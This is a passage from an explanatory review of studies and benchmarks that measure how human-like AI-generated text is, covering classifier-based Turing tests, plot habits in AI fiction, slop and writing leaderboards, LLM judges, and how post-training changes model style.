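Most of the 30 models are old. Simple measures of lexical richness fall as a text gets longer, and the experiment by Dubois and colleagues showed that sampling settings can raise or lower lexical richness. Vocabulary may help to separate human from machine-generated text in many settings, but it isn't safe to assume that machines use fewer different words.

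### A computational Turing test

Social scientists increasingly use language models to simulate people online, which makes sense only if the models write like those people. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*. They collected 20 replies from each of 250 X users, 492 users of Reddit's politics forum and 59 groups of similar Bluesky accounts. Nine open models, most of them small, then wrote one-sentence replies to the same posts in the style of each user.

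Pagan and colleagues ran a "Turing test" with a classifier as the judge instead of a person. They trained BERT, an older language model often used for classification, on equal numbers of human and machine replies and tested it on fresh ones. When the models writing the replies had only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. An accuracy of 85% implies a total variation distance of at least 0.7, by the formula for the best possible judge. A second classifier, which used named features, relied heavily on a score for toxic language. People and models also differed widely in their use of emotion words.

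The researchers then tried to make the models more human-like:

| Change | Effect on the classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adding a description of the user | Little change, sometimes a rise |
| Adding ten of the user's own replies | Down about 2 to 6 points |
| Adding related posts by the user | Down a further 2 to 10 points |
| Training the model on the platform's replies | Mixed; often a rise for base models |
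| Choosing the most human-looking of 20 replies | Typically down 5 to 10 points |

After all this, accuracy was still 70% to 80%. Base models were the hardest to identify, and the one large model (70 billion parameters) was no harder to identify than the small ones. As the other differences shrank, average word length became the most useful feature. Nieth and colleagues also found that models and people differed in word length in all five registers they studied, so this is one of the more consistent findings in this literature.

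Pagan and colleagues also measured how close each machine reply was in meaning to the user's actual reply. They compared embeddings of the two replies by cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. The reported medians vary by a few hundredths between parts of the paper.

| Replies | X | Reddit | Bluesky |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a description of the user only | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
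| With the changes that best lowered detection | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| The same, choosing the closest in meaning of 20 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| The same, choosing the most human-looking of 20 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.32 |

The researchers conclude that style and meaning are competing goals. The first two rows support this, since the changes that made replies harder to detect also moved them further from what the user had said, though the effect is modest. In the last row, however, choosing the most human-looking reply left similarity about the same as making no choice. The two methods of choosing picked the same reply 5% to 10% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Within a batch of replies, style and meaning therefore seem almost unrelated, which is a weaker claim than that they compete.

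The similarity scores also have no human baseline. Two people who answer the same post may say quite different things, so a similarity of 0.2 could be normal between two human answers.

### Habits of plot

Some features of a story, unlike word length and contractions, appear only over several pages. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) aims to measure these features without using style. A model inferred a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then each wrote a story from every prompt, apart from 24 refusals. The resulting 61,608 stories, including the human originals, average about 4,750 words.

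The features are questions about the story, such as how often it jumps in time or whether the narrator comments on its theme. GPT-5.1 summarized the narrative structure of 600 stories, compared those written from the same prompt, and proposed questions that distinguished the sources. After the researchers merged duplicates, 304 questions remained, and Gemini 3 Flash answered them for every story. Its answers agreed well with human ones in a check of 240 items. The researchers excluded the 47 questions that touched on style and trained a classifier on the other 257.

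The classifier reached a macro-F1 of 93.2% on stories it had not seen. Five out of six stories are machine-written, so always answering "AI" would give an accuracy of 83% but a macro-F1 of only about 45%. Including the style questions raised the score to 96.0%. The table shows how common some of the habits were.

| Habit | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
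| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's choices bring about the ending | 69% | 46% |
| Emotions appear mainly as bodily sensations | 81% | 38% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |
| The story refers to specific texts or authors | 24% | 47% |
| The narrator addresses the reader directly | 7% | 28% |

No single habit would identify a machine, since half of the human narrators explain the theme too, but several habits together are stronger evidence. If a story were equally likely at the start to be by a human or an AI, and the first, second and fourth habits were independent, a story with all three would have an 81% chance of being by an AI. The classifier combines far more than three answers, although many of them overlap.

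Changing the vocabulary doesn't remove these habits because they depend on how the scenes fit together. An editor can cut the word "tapestry" without touching the next sentence, but to add a flashback that changes the meaning of an earlier scene, they have to rewrite both scenes and adjust what the characters know in between. Developers can also train away a verbal habit, as OpenAI did when it greatly reduced the number of em dashes in GPT-5.4's writing.

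Russell and colleagues tested this by having Gemini rewrite clichés, overblown descriptions and similar faults in 278 of its own stories. The classifier's macro-F1 fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%, which shows that plot habits remain after line editing. They may not persist in the next generation of models, which developers could train to plot differently.

The stories also contained stronger evidence than plot. A classifier that processed at most the first 512 tokens of each text reached 99.9%. The narrative features are still valuable because they show what the models do differently, and because they may still work when wording no longer distinguishes machine-generated text from human writing.

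The human and AI stories differed in more than who wrote them. The human stories had passed through editors and publishers, while the AI stories were first attempts. The models also wrote from a stated premise, which might have encouraged them to spell out a theme.

Russell and colleagues found that human stories are more unusual, too. They measured how far each story's answers were from those of its 25 nearest neighbours. For 57.8% of prompts, the human story was the most unusual of the six. This overstates the difference, because there were five AI stories for every human one, so each AI story had more AI stories to be close to. A fairer method is to measure each story's distance from the average for its own source. By that measure, human stories were about a fifth further from their average than a typical model's stories were from theirs.

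### What a distance leaves out

A distance reflects only the features used to calculate it. A model could match human writing on all 67 of Biber's features and still end every story with a moral. Scores that count stock phrases cover even less of the language.

The choice of human texts matters just as much. Nieth and colleagues compared machine fiction with stories from a Reddit forum, whereas StoryScope used stories published in books. A model that wrote exactly like the published authors would probably still differ from the Reddit users. "Most human-like" therefore means closest to a particular group of people writing for a particular purpose.

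A measurable difference may also be too small for readers to notice. With enough texts, even a tiny difference in average word length will exceed the human-to-human range. Standardization also gives a shift of one standard deviation the same weight for every feature, including both contractions, which readers see constantly, and phrases such as "the house in which", which are rare in speech. Only a test with readers can show which differences they care about.

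A small distance also doesn't mean that the writing is good. If someone shuffles the sentences within each of 600 news articles, nearly every feature rate stays the same, so the distance from the originals is close to 0, but nobody could follow the news in the shuffled versions. Some embeddings also fail to detect shuffling. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the sentences of human passages, MMD with a common embedding model scored them no higher than it would score intact human text. Shuffling the words raised the score by less than half a standard deviation.

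## Benchmarks that rank models by how their writing reads

Someone choosing a model to draft letters may prefer to look up a published ranking than run a test. Benchmarks that rank models as writers give every model the same prompts and score all the answers in the same way. They are easy to confuse with benchmarks that rank detectors, because both contain a lot of machine-written text. RAID, a 2024 benchmark by Liam Dugan and colleagues, tested detectors on a shared set of texts. It found that detectors' performance depends heavily on the domain, the model and the sampling settings, as *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) recounts. Epoch AI's test of three commercial detectors is also of this kind. If the rows of the results table are detectors, the benchmark doesn't show which model writes most like a person.

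Most benchmarks that rank models by their writing include no human text. Crowd-voted leaderboards and most creative-writing benchmarks only compare models with one another. MirrorBench and the register comparison by Nieth and colleagues do include human writing.

### Four habits that a program can count

SlopBench, from September 2026, ranks 18 models by how much slop they produce. Roongta and colleagues had each model write up to ten answers to each of 112 tasks, such as turning down a discount or reporting a delay. The tasks call for 30 emails, 27 essays, 27 workplace chat messages and 28 social media posts. The models produced 19,928 texts in all. A program counts four habits and gives each a score from 0 to 100, where higher means more slop.

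| Habit | Calculation | Compared with | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess length | 100 × average of max(0, words / limit − 1) | The upper limit set for the task | 35% |
| Repeated openers | 100 × (p − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N) | The model's other answers to the same task | 30% |
| Flat paragraph rhythm | 100 × (1 − v_model / v_human) | Human texts from the same domain | 20% |
| Stock constructions | Average score for up to 16 phrases and marks | Human texts from the same domain | 15% |

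For length, a 150-word answer to a task with a 100-word limit counts as 0.5, and an answer under the limit counts as 0. The program averages these numbers before capping the result at 100, so a few very long answers can dominate the score. DeepSeek V4 Pro usually stayed well under the limit, but three of its 1,120 answers exceeded 2,100 words when the task asked for 25 to 70. Its length score was 19.2, the worst of all the models, but would have been 8.3 if the program had capped each answer separately.

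For openers, p is the share of a model's N answers to a task that begin with the most common first five words. If six answers out of ten begin alike, the score is 56. Mistral Large scored 91.2, so about nine in ten of its answers to a typical task started with the same five words. It still scored 90.0 without greetings such as "Hi Carol", so greetings explain little of the repetition.

For rhythm, v is the standard deviation of paragraph lengths. If v were 20 words in human emails and 15 in a model's, the model would score 25. The measure works only for email. The human blog posts and tweets had lost their paragraph breaks, so the program drops rhythm in those domains and spreads its weight over the other habits. In workplace chat, every model varied its paragraph lengths more than people did, so all scored 0.

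The constructions include "delve", "reach out", "not X but Y" and em dashes. Each scores 0 if the model uses it no more often than people do, and 100 at three times the human rate. The typical model used "delve" no more than people did in any domain, and "not X but Y" more than people did only in essays, though both are notorious signs of AI writing. Models used 1.5 to 16.5 em dashes per 1,000 words, compared with at most 0.04 in the human texts. But those texts are old emails from the company Enron, blog posts, tweets from around 2009 and Discord messages, whose writers may have typed hyphens instead.

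SlopBench measures repetitiveness better than human-likeness. Only its rhythm and constructions scores use human writing, and together they make up 35% of the total weight. On one follow-up email, 78% of the models started with the same five words. The task may leave little choice, but nobody measured how often ten people would open the same email the same way.

### Why the order changes

The table shows some of the results, where rank 1 has the least slop. Roongta and colleagues estimated the ranges by recalculating the ranking 500 times, each time with a random selection of the tasks.

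| Model | Overall | Email | Essays | Chat | Social posts | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 21.1 | 26.9 | 16.7 | 16.1 | 24.6 | 1–3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 23.1 | 35.7 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 23.0 | 1–7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.8 | 20.3 | 20.9 | 13.5 | 40.4 | 1–11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.9 | 33.6 | 27.4 | 18.1 | 20.6 | 3–7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 27.8 | 39.3 | 18.9 | 21.8 | 30.9 | 7–10 |
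| Claude Fable 5 | 35.6 | 43.4 | 32.1 | 27.0 | 39.8 | 16–17 |
| Mistral Large | 40.6 | 39.9 | 42.6 | 32.1 | 47.8 | 18 |

Kimi K2.6 has the best overall score but doesn't rank first in any domain. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranks first of the 18 models for email and chat, but second worst for social posts. For someone choosing a model for one kind of writing, the column for that domain is more useful than the overall score.

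The weights affect the ranking because models have different faults. DeepSeek does better than Kimi on openers and rhythm but worse on length and constructions, so either can rank higher depending on the weights. The researchers chose the published weights themselves. When they tried 500 random sets of weights, Mistral Large ranked last in 97% of them and Kimi ranked first in 58%, but none reproduced the full order. Openers have the most influence because their scores vary far more than those for the other habits. Ranking the models by openers alone gives nearly the same order as the full score (rank correlation 0.92).

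Roongta and colleagues looked for outside support for SlopBench's scores and found none. Website visitors picked the sloppier of two answers, but their votes had almost no correlation with the scores. There were too few votes for this to count against SlopBench, since a simulation in which all the models were equally sloppy produced most of the same spread between models. Pangram labelled all 18 texts that the researchers sent it as 100% AI-generated, so it couldn't rank them. The results from MTLD, the measure of vocabulary variety used in the sampling experiment, were the opposite of what they expected. Every model had a more varied vocabulary than the human texts in every domain, though some of the human texts are very short. Even in email, where the lengths are similar, the models scored 107 to 150 and people scored 101.5.

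All three researchers work for Slashy, a company that sells an AI email program and chooses models for it. They disclose this, and they published the texts and the scoring program, so anyone can recalculate the results with other weights. Developers could train models on the tasks, which are also public.

### What editors call slop

Readers complain about more than openers and em dashes. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 practitioners in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy to define slop, and sorted the definitions into seven faults.

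| Theme | Faults |
|---|---|
| Usefulness of the information | Low density; irrelevance |
| Quality of the information | Errors; bias, including the lack of a point of view where one is needed |
| Style | Repetitive or formulaic structure; incoherence; unsuitable tone |

Irrelevance came up most often, in 9 of the 19 definitions, followed by errors and repetition, in 7 each. SlopBench covers only part of the last row.

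Three professional copy editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries. They said whether each text was slop before marking the faulty passages. To measure agreement on the verdict, the researchers used Cohen's κ:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The three pairs of editors scored −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. On average, the editors called 36% of the texts slop. Two people who each picked 36% of texts at random would agree 54% of the time, and a κ of 0.11 would mean agreeing only 59% of the time. Shaib and colleagues caution that κ can look poor when one answer is much rarer than the other, but a second statistic that is less sensitive to this was also low, at 0.07 to 0.21.

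The editors agreed much more about where the problems were than about whether a text was slop. In the news articles, 64% to 80% of the passages that one editor marked overlapped with passages marked by another, depending on the pair. The more passages an editor marked, the more likely they were to call the text slop (a correlation of 0.63). The editors seem to have noticed many of the same faults while disagreeing about how many a text can have before it becomes slop. A benchmark might therefore get more consistent results by asking people to mark faults than by asking whether a text is slop.

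The faults that best predicted a verdict of slop also varied with the kind of text. They were errors and poor structure for the short answers, and tone, coherence, density, relevance and bias for news.

No automatic method came close to replacing the editors. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini received the editors' full guide but labeled only 3% to 8% of the texts as slop, and their agreement with the editors was no better than chance. The best statistical model of measurable features used only grammatical structure and reached an AUROC of 0.68. A model could score 0 on SlopBench and still write what these editors would call slop, for instance by answering a question that wasn't asked.

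### People and models on the same language tasks

The Human-Likeness Benchmark (*HLB*; Duan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares 20 models with 1,905 people on the same ten experiments from psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. In one experiment, participants had to say how many of each animal Moses took aboard the ark. Many people answer without noticing that it should be Noah. In another, participants chose between "math" and "mathematics" to finish a sentence. People tend to prefer the shorter word when the context makes the meaning predictable.

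Each model answered every item 100 times. The score compares how often people and the model gave each answer:

score = 1 − ½ × [KL(P ‖ M) + KL(Q ‖ M)]

Here P is the distribution of people's answers, Q is the model's and M is the average of the two. With logarithms to base 2, the score is 1 if the distributions match and 0 if they have no answer in common. Suppose that 60% of people fall for the Moses question and a model does so 10% of the time. The model scores 0.79 rather than 1 because it is right more often than people are. This is reasonable for a measure of resemblance, but it means that a more capable model can score lower.

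Llama 3.1 70B had the highest overall score, 66.5 out of 100. GPT-4o scored 58.6, not significantly different from the older GPT-3.5's 58.3. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model got less human-like, falling from 62.8 in version 0.1 to 52.5 in version 0.3.

In the task with the lowest scores, people read a sentence that used "post" to mean a job and later saw the word again. In Duan and colleagues' example, 20% of people then thought of the job meaning, compared with 52% of Llama 3.1 70B's responses. The formula gives a score of about 92 for these percentages, but the published score for the task is 6. Either the published score depends on finer categories than the two percentages, or it contains an error. The task counts for a tenth of the total, so small differences in the overall ranking are hard to trust.

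All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is now mainly of historical interest. The method would still work on current models, ideally with one group of people scored against another as a baseline. *Deep Persona* (Dror, Elyoseph et al., 2026) notes that the benchmark tests isolated responses. A model could match people on all ten tasks and still write essays that don't read as human-written.

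### Lists of AI phrases as a target

Novelcrafter, which makes software for novelists, runs *NC Bench*, a benchmark that relies on counts and which it advertises as "objective tests, not AI judges". The "AI-isms" category covers words, adverbs and names that Novelcrafter associates with AI, and models score higher for using fewer of them. In June 2026, the category ranked 118 models. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite led with 93.4%, followed by GPT-5 with 92.1% and GPT-5.4 with 91.6%, and GPT-4.1 Nano came last with 68.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro later topped the whole benchmark with 96.4% and 96.3%, but the overall score also includes tasks such as summarizing and translation.

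A model's rank depends on what the program counts. Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked 113th on the AI-isms list but first for *Sentence opener variety* in NC Bench (2026), with 93.0%. NC Bench also gave a single horror story by Qwen 3.7 Flash opposite scores, 0% for AI-ism words and 100% for avoiding clichés.

Counting listed words is objective only once someone has chosen the list, and a human writer who likes those words would lose points too. *Slop Guard* (2026) describes a program that checks prose for such patterns, drawing on existing lists and on data from EQ-Bench, another benchmark, in which "delves" became 25 times as common after 2023. Anyone can revise a text until a checker like this finds nothing. A developer could also raise a model's score without changing the model, by having it write twenty drafts and submitting the one with the fewest listed words.

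Although readers might well prefer the cleaner drafts, a better score doesn't mean that the underlying habit is gone. When GPT-6-sol revised its papers, it used "rather than" slightly less and "X, not Y" much more. Gemini edited out its own clichés but kept its plot habits.

### Judges with tastes of their own

A benchmark can score more than a list of phrases by using a language model as a judge. EQ-Bench does this in two separate tests. Its creative-writing leaderboard uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet to compare and score stories. The developers cut each text to 4,000 characters to reduce the advantage of longer stories, but they warn that they don't correct for a judge's preference for its own writing.

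The other test, EQ-Bench 3, covers emotional intelligence in role-plays. It includes a "Humanlike" score from 0 to 10 for "How natural and human-like the response feels." The judge is again Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with no human reply to compare against. The score is purely informational and doesn't count towards the ranking. It is one model's rating of another, which may be useful for spotting a stiff style but doesn't measure how far a response is from human writing.

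The data company Surge AI gives an example of how a judge's preferences can distort a ranking. A user asked for a short story about leaving high school for college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. Kimi K2 Instruct, then second on EQ-Bench's creative-writing leaderboard, wrote a story with four metaphors in its first five sentences, including one about a hound circling a tree. Several professional writers all preferred a story by Gemini 3 Flash. EQ-Bench's judge preferred Kimi's story, and even rated it higher for avoiding clichés.

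Surge AI says that this judge agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time", which is worse than chance. The wording suggests that this is the lowest of several figures, and Surge AI runs a competing benchmark. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories and found that it matched human preferences 73% of the time, the best result for any judge without special training. Reward models trained on similar pairs reached 78%. These results are compatible, because Reddit users and professional writers like different things. Any report of a judge's accuracy therefore has to describe the people the judge is supposed to agree with. If developers train a model on the judge's scores, the model can pick up the judge's preferences.

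Some quality tests do include human texts. *WebNovelBench* (2026) had 24 models write stories from synopses and used an LLM judge's scores to rank each model by percentile against more than 4,000 Chinese web novels. Like a high win rate against human writers, a percentile near the top would show that a model writes differently from most of the novelists.

### Professional writers as judges

Surge AI built Hemingway-bench around slower human judgments. Its judges, who include screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copy editors, made over 5,000 comparisons between pairs of unlabelled model responses and scored qualities such as coherence and humour. Many prompts resemble everyday requests, such as for a bedtime story or an email to a landlord.

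In August 2026, Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench* listed 35 entries. Claude Fable 5 led with a rating of 1118 (95% confidence interval 1097 to 1139), followed by Gemini 3.6 Flash with 1075, Gemini 3.1 Pro with 1069, and Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash with 1066 each. Amazon's Nova 2 Pro was last with 754. On the usual scale for such ratings, judges would prefer Claude Fable 5 to Gemini 3.6 Flash about 56% of the time and to Nova 2 Pro about 89%. Most entries near the top are too close together to rank with confidence.

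Kimi K2 Instruct, second on EQ-Bench in the earlier comparison, was 33rd on Hemingway-bench. Hemingway-bench's rankings also differ sharply from SlopBench's. Among the ten models on both lists, those with more measured slop tended to get higher ratings from professional writers, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Claude Fable 5 had the second-highest slop score, and Kimi K2.6, which had the lowest, is 16th on Hemingway-bench.

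That is a small sample with different prompts, and nobody has shown that slop causes the higher ratings. A capable model might reuse one good opening in all ten answers, which SlopBench penalizes. A Hemingway-bench judge comparing two responses would never see that repetition, so both benchmarks could be right about what they measure.

Surge AI supplies the judges from its own platform and sells training data for AI models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that expert human judgment beats automatic scoring. It published some of the responses with the judges' reasons, so readers can assess the judges' taste themselves.

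### Ratings that move with the pool

A rating based on comparisons depends on the other models in the pool, so it can change even if a model's own writing stays the same. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* page describes this problem in Lech Mazur's story benchmark. The benchmark used to give each model an average score from 0 to 10 from a panel of seven LLM judges, but it now compares stories in pairs and recalculates the ratings as models join or leave. Epoch AI therefore stopped updating its copy of the results, which ends with the last absolute scores, from August 2025.

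Suppose three models have ratings of 100, 0 and −100, and the benchmark always sets the average to 0. A new model then joins, 100 points better than the best of them. The ratings become 150, 50, −50 and −150, so each older model has dropped by 50 points. The gaps between the older models stay the same, which makes gaps safer to compare over time than ratings. In practice, even the gaps can shift as new opponents bring new comparisons.

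A model's rank can fall for the same reason, even if its writing hasn't got worse. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 held the first three places when Surge AI introduced Hemingway-bench. By August 2026 they were 9th, 8th and 17th, mostly behind newer models.

Scores on SlopBench's website have a similar problem, although those in the paper don't. The site rescales each habit between the best and worst models currently listed, and takes 40% of the total from visitors' votes. Roongta and colleagues report that one system scored 24.6 when the site listed 18 models and 21.8 when it listed 39. For the 18 models in the paper, the site's ranking and the paper's have a correlation of only 0.21. Anyone quoting a SlopBench score should therefore say whether it comes from the site or the paper, and give its date.

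### The benchmarks side by side

| Benchmark | Question | Judge | Human baseline | Latest results | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlopBench | How repetitive and padded is everyday writing? | A program that counts four habits | Old texts from the same domains, for two of the four habits | September 2026: Kimi K2.6 has the least slop, Mistral Large the most | Relevance, accuracy and coherence |
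| Human-Likeness Benchmark | Does a model respond to language tasks as people do? | A comparison of answer distributions | 1,905 people on the same tasks | 2024: Llama 3.1 70B first, with 66.5 | Anything longer than a short response |
| EQ-Bench | Is the creative writing good? Do role-play replies feel human? | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None | Early 2026: Kimi K2 Instruct second for creative writing | The judge's own tastes |
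| NC Bench, AI-isms | Does fiction avoid listed words and names? | A program with fixed lists | None | June 2026: Seed 2.0 Lite first, with 93.4% | Habits that are not on the lists |
| Hemingway-bench | Which response do professional writers prefer? | Writers from Surge AI's platform | None | August 2026: Claude Fable 5 first, with 1118 | Repetition across answers; resemblance to human writing |

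## Measuring what post-training does to a model's writing

To measure what post-training contributes, researchers give a base model and its post-trained version the same opening of a human text, then compare both continuations with what the person wrote next. The two models share an architecture and pretraining, so a systematic difference between their continuations comes from post-training or from how the researchers prompted them. Rankings of finished assistants cannot show where their writing habits come from. All the continuations should be about the same length, because many measures change with length.

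### Two measures on the same openings

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues took 100 openings from each of five kinds of text and had eight pairs of open models continue them. The openings are 75 to 100 tokens long, and nearly all predate ChatGPT. The researchers kept only continuations whose length was within 20% of the human continuation's.

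Their first measure, overlap density, looks for wording that people have used before. For a text of N words,

overlap density = (1/N) × Σ ℓ_i

where ℓ_i is the length of the longest run of words that starts at word i and appears somewhere in a large reference collection. Suppose the collection contains "the bridge" and "ate my homework" but never "bridge ate". In the text "the bridge ate my homework", the runs are 2, 1, 3, 2 and 1 words long, so the density is 9/5, or 1.8. The real collection contains about 600 billion tokens of text, nearly all from before 2023.

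| Domain | Human | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.22 | 8.82 | 6.25 |
| Fiction | 10.27 | 6.76 | 5.16 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.11 | 5.11 | 4.78 |
| College essays | 10.73 | 5.70 | 4.87 |
| News | 11.74 | 7.78 | 5.34 |

The post-trained models overlapped less than the base models in every domain, by 6% for opinion pieces and up to 31% for news. The human scores are harder to interpret because the collection draws on some of the same sources as the human texts, including Reddit and the essay website, so some passages may match copies of themselves. Base models may also have reproduced passages from their training text, which would raise their scores. A high score doesn't indicate good writing, since a text made of clichés would also get one.

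The second measure was how often seven detectors flagged the texts as machine-generated. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained texts and 9.2% of the base texts. GPTZero flagged 84.5% of the post-trained texts and 2.9% of the base texts. Fast-DetectGPT was the only detector that did not flag the post-trained texts more often than the base texts, and it also wrongly flagged more human texts.

### Other explanations for the gap

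The gap of 89 percentage points may reflect Pangram's training data rather than base models writing almost like people. Most people use assistants, so the machine texts in a commercial detector's training data probably come mainly from post-trained models. Pangram may miss base-model text because it was trained on few examples of it.

To check what post-training does to a model's writing, researchers can train a classifier on text from the base model. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do LLMs write like humans?* with two sizes of Llama 3, each in a base and a post-trained version, and with GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. They split each human text, drawn from six genres, into two passages of about 500 words, had each model continue the first passage, and counted 66 of Biber's features in the resulting texts. They then trained a separate classifier for each model to tell its writing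 from human writing.

A simple classifier, which adds up the evidence from each feature, was right about 75% of the time for the base models and well over 90% for the post-trained ones. A more flexible classifier, which could also combine features, typically reached 93% to 98%, though the base models were still harder to identify. Base text therefore contains much more evidence of its origin than Pangram's 9.2% suggests. Pagan and colleagues' classifier for social media replies supports the same conclusion. Pangram is probably right that the base models are closer to human writing than the post-trained ones, but it overstates how close they are.

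Filtering the base texts could also explain the difference. Base models sometimes loop or become incoherent, so Anand and colleagues removed such texts and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to choose among the rest. This was meant to make the test stricter, since broken text is easy to dismiss. But the 9.2% therefore applies only to selected base texts, and a base model's typical output might be easier to detect. The filter can't explain the whole difference, because Reinhart and colleagues kept repetitive base texts, including one that repeats the name Deborah 308 times, and still found the base models closer to human writing.

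The prompts also differed. The base models received a document to continue, while the post-trained models received a chat instruction, such as "Write a news article about the following", and the opening words to use. When Anand and colleagues gave the base and post-trained versions of three models the same plain document, post-training still raised the detection rate, by 51 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 31 for Qwen2.5 7B and 90 for Gemma 2 9B. The prompt format accounts for part of the original gap, and for some models perhaps most of it.

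A prompt can change a model's style considerably even when its training stays the same. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo either a short instruction to continue a text or the long system prompt that ChatGPT used in 2023. With the system prompt, its style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style with the short instruction.

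None of this shows that readers would take base text for human writing. Anand and colleagues did not ask readers who had written the texts. In their study, an LLM judge preferred the post-trained text to the base text in 94% of comparisons for fluency and 97% for relevance. One of the researchers, who rated a small sample without knowing which model wrote what, also preferred the post-trained text on both. A base model's story may get past a detector but still fail to hold a reader's interest.

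### What changes in the writing

Counting grammatical features shows what the detectors may be responding to. In the texts that Reinhart and colleagues collected, post-trained models used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people did, and nominalizations one and a half to two times as often. The base models used both at close to human rates, and making the model larger changed little.

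Post-training also changed vocabulary. Compared with people, the base version of Llama 3 70B most overused "bananas", "paperback" and "bam", apparently because of a few odd texts. The post-trained version most overused "unease", at 63 times the human rate, and "palpable", at 47 times. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and put "tapestry" in 23% of its texts, whatever the genre. These words are strange in a news report or a television script, though novelists use them too.

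Models from different companies share some of the new style. When Reinhart and colleagues tested their classifiers on scientific abstracts written by GPT-3.5, those trained on text from post-trained models did better than chance. Those trained on text from Llama's base models were right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

Milička and colleagues compared a model's drift in style with the drift within a human text. They scored each text on the six dimensions that Biber derived from the features. For each dimension,

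score = (average difference between the human and machine continuations) / (standard error of the difference between the two halves of the human texts)

A combined score then measures the distance across all six dimensions. The standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows, so the same shift in style gets a higher score in a larger collection. Scores are therefore safest to compare within one collection.

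The 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 did best in English. Its continuations were about as close to the human ones as the two halves of the human texts were to each other. An older base model, davinci-002, also did well, particularly on a dimension where most assistants failed. It is a useful comparison because it predates the spread of chatbot text online. Newer base models may have learned some assistant style from their pretraining data. If so, comparing them with their post-trained versions would understate the effect of post-training.

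The researchers could not repeat the comparison properly in Czech, because neither of these base models produced usable Czech. The best model in Czech, Claude 3 Opus, had a combined score close to 40, which even the worst models in English barely exceeded. The Czech scores don't isolate the effect of post-training, since a lack of Czech training text could have the same effect. Temperature made no systematic difference in either language.

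*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared two generations of models on opening paragraphs from *The New York Times*. The older models were base models from 2023, and the newer ones were post-trained models run in 2025.

| Texts | Average sentence length, in tokens | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer | Fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists, 2023 | 22.3 | 33% | 13% |
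| Base models, 2023 | 18.2 to 19.4 | 35% to 39% | 10% to 13% |
| Journalists, 2025 | 22.2 | 32% | 12% |
| Post-trained models, 2025 | 25.6 to 29.9 | 1% to 4% | 2% |

Short sentences make up a third of the journalists' sentences but had almost disappeared from the newer models' writing. But the two groups of models also differed in size, maker and prompt. The prompt for the newer models asked for a paragraph of several sentences, "e.g. two-three", which may have led to longer sentences. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, which appears in both groups in different versions, is the closest to a matched pair. Its share of short sentences fell from 38% to 4%.

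To measure variety, Gude and colleagues used the Shannon index:

H = −Σ p × ln(p)

where p is the share of each grammatical construction. A writer who uses two constructions equally often scores 0.69, and one who uses the first 90% of the time scores 0.33. The journalists had the most varied grammar, followed by the base models and then the post-trained ones. The order was different for types of word, such as kinds of verb or pronoun. There the base models were more varied than the journalists, and the post-trained models less so. A base model can therefore miss the human level too, in the opposite direction.

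### The em dash

The em dash, probably the best-known habit of machine writing, is an exception to the simple account of these results, in which a base model writes like a person and post-training adds the machine habits. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) compared essays on ten everyday topics written by the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model used 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words, and the post-trained model used none.

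The base figure comes from only four dashes in 8,186 words. If both versions used dashes at the same rate, all four would land in the base model's essays about 5% of the time. The post-trained version's zero is more reliable, because two post-trained Llama models wrote about 40,000 words in the main experiment without an em dash.

Post-training seems to have removed the model's em dashes, which are supposedly a machine habit, but this did not make its em dash use more human. The base model already used fewer than the human average, which was 3.23 per 1,000 words in the eight published essays Freeburg used as a baseline. The essays varied widely, from 0.33 to 17.12.

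Post-trained models from other companies averaged between 1.28 and 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words, with GPT-4.1 at the top. Freeburg argues that post-training amplified a weak tendency in those models and suppressed it in Llama. This is plausible, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged adjusting ChatGPT's use of em dashes in response to users' preferences. But the experiment did not include base versions of the models that use many dashes, so it could not show that post-training increased their use of them. It does show that the effect of post-training on a particular habit depends on who did the training.

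### Which stage is responsible

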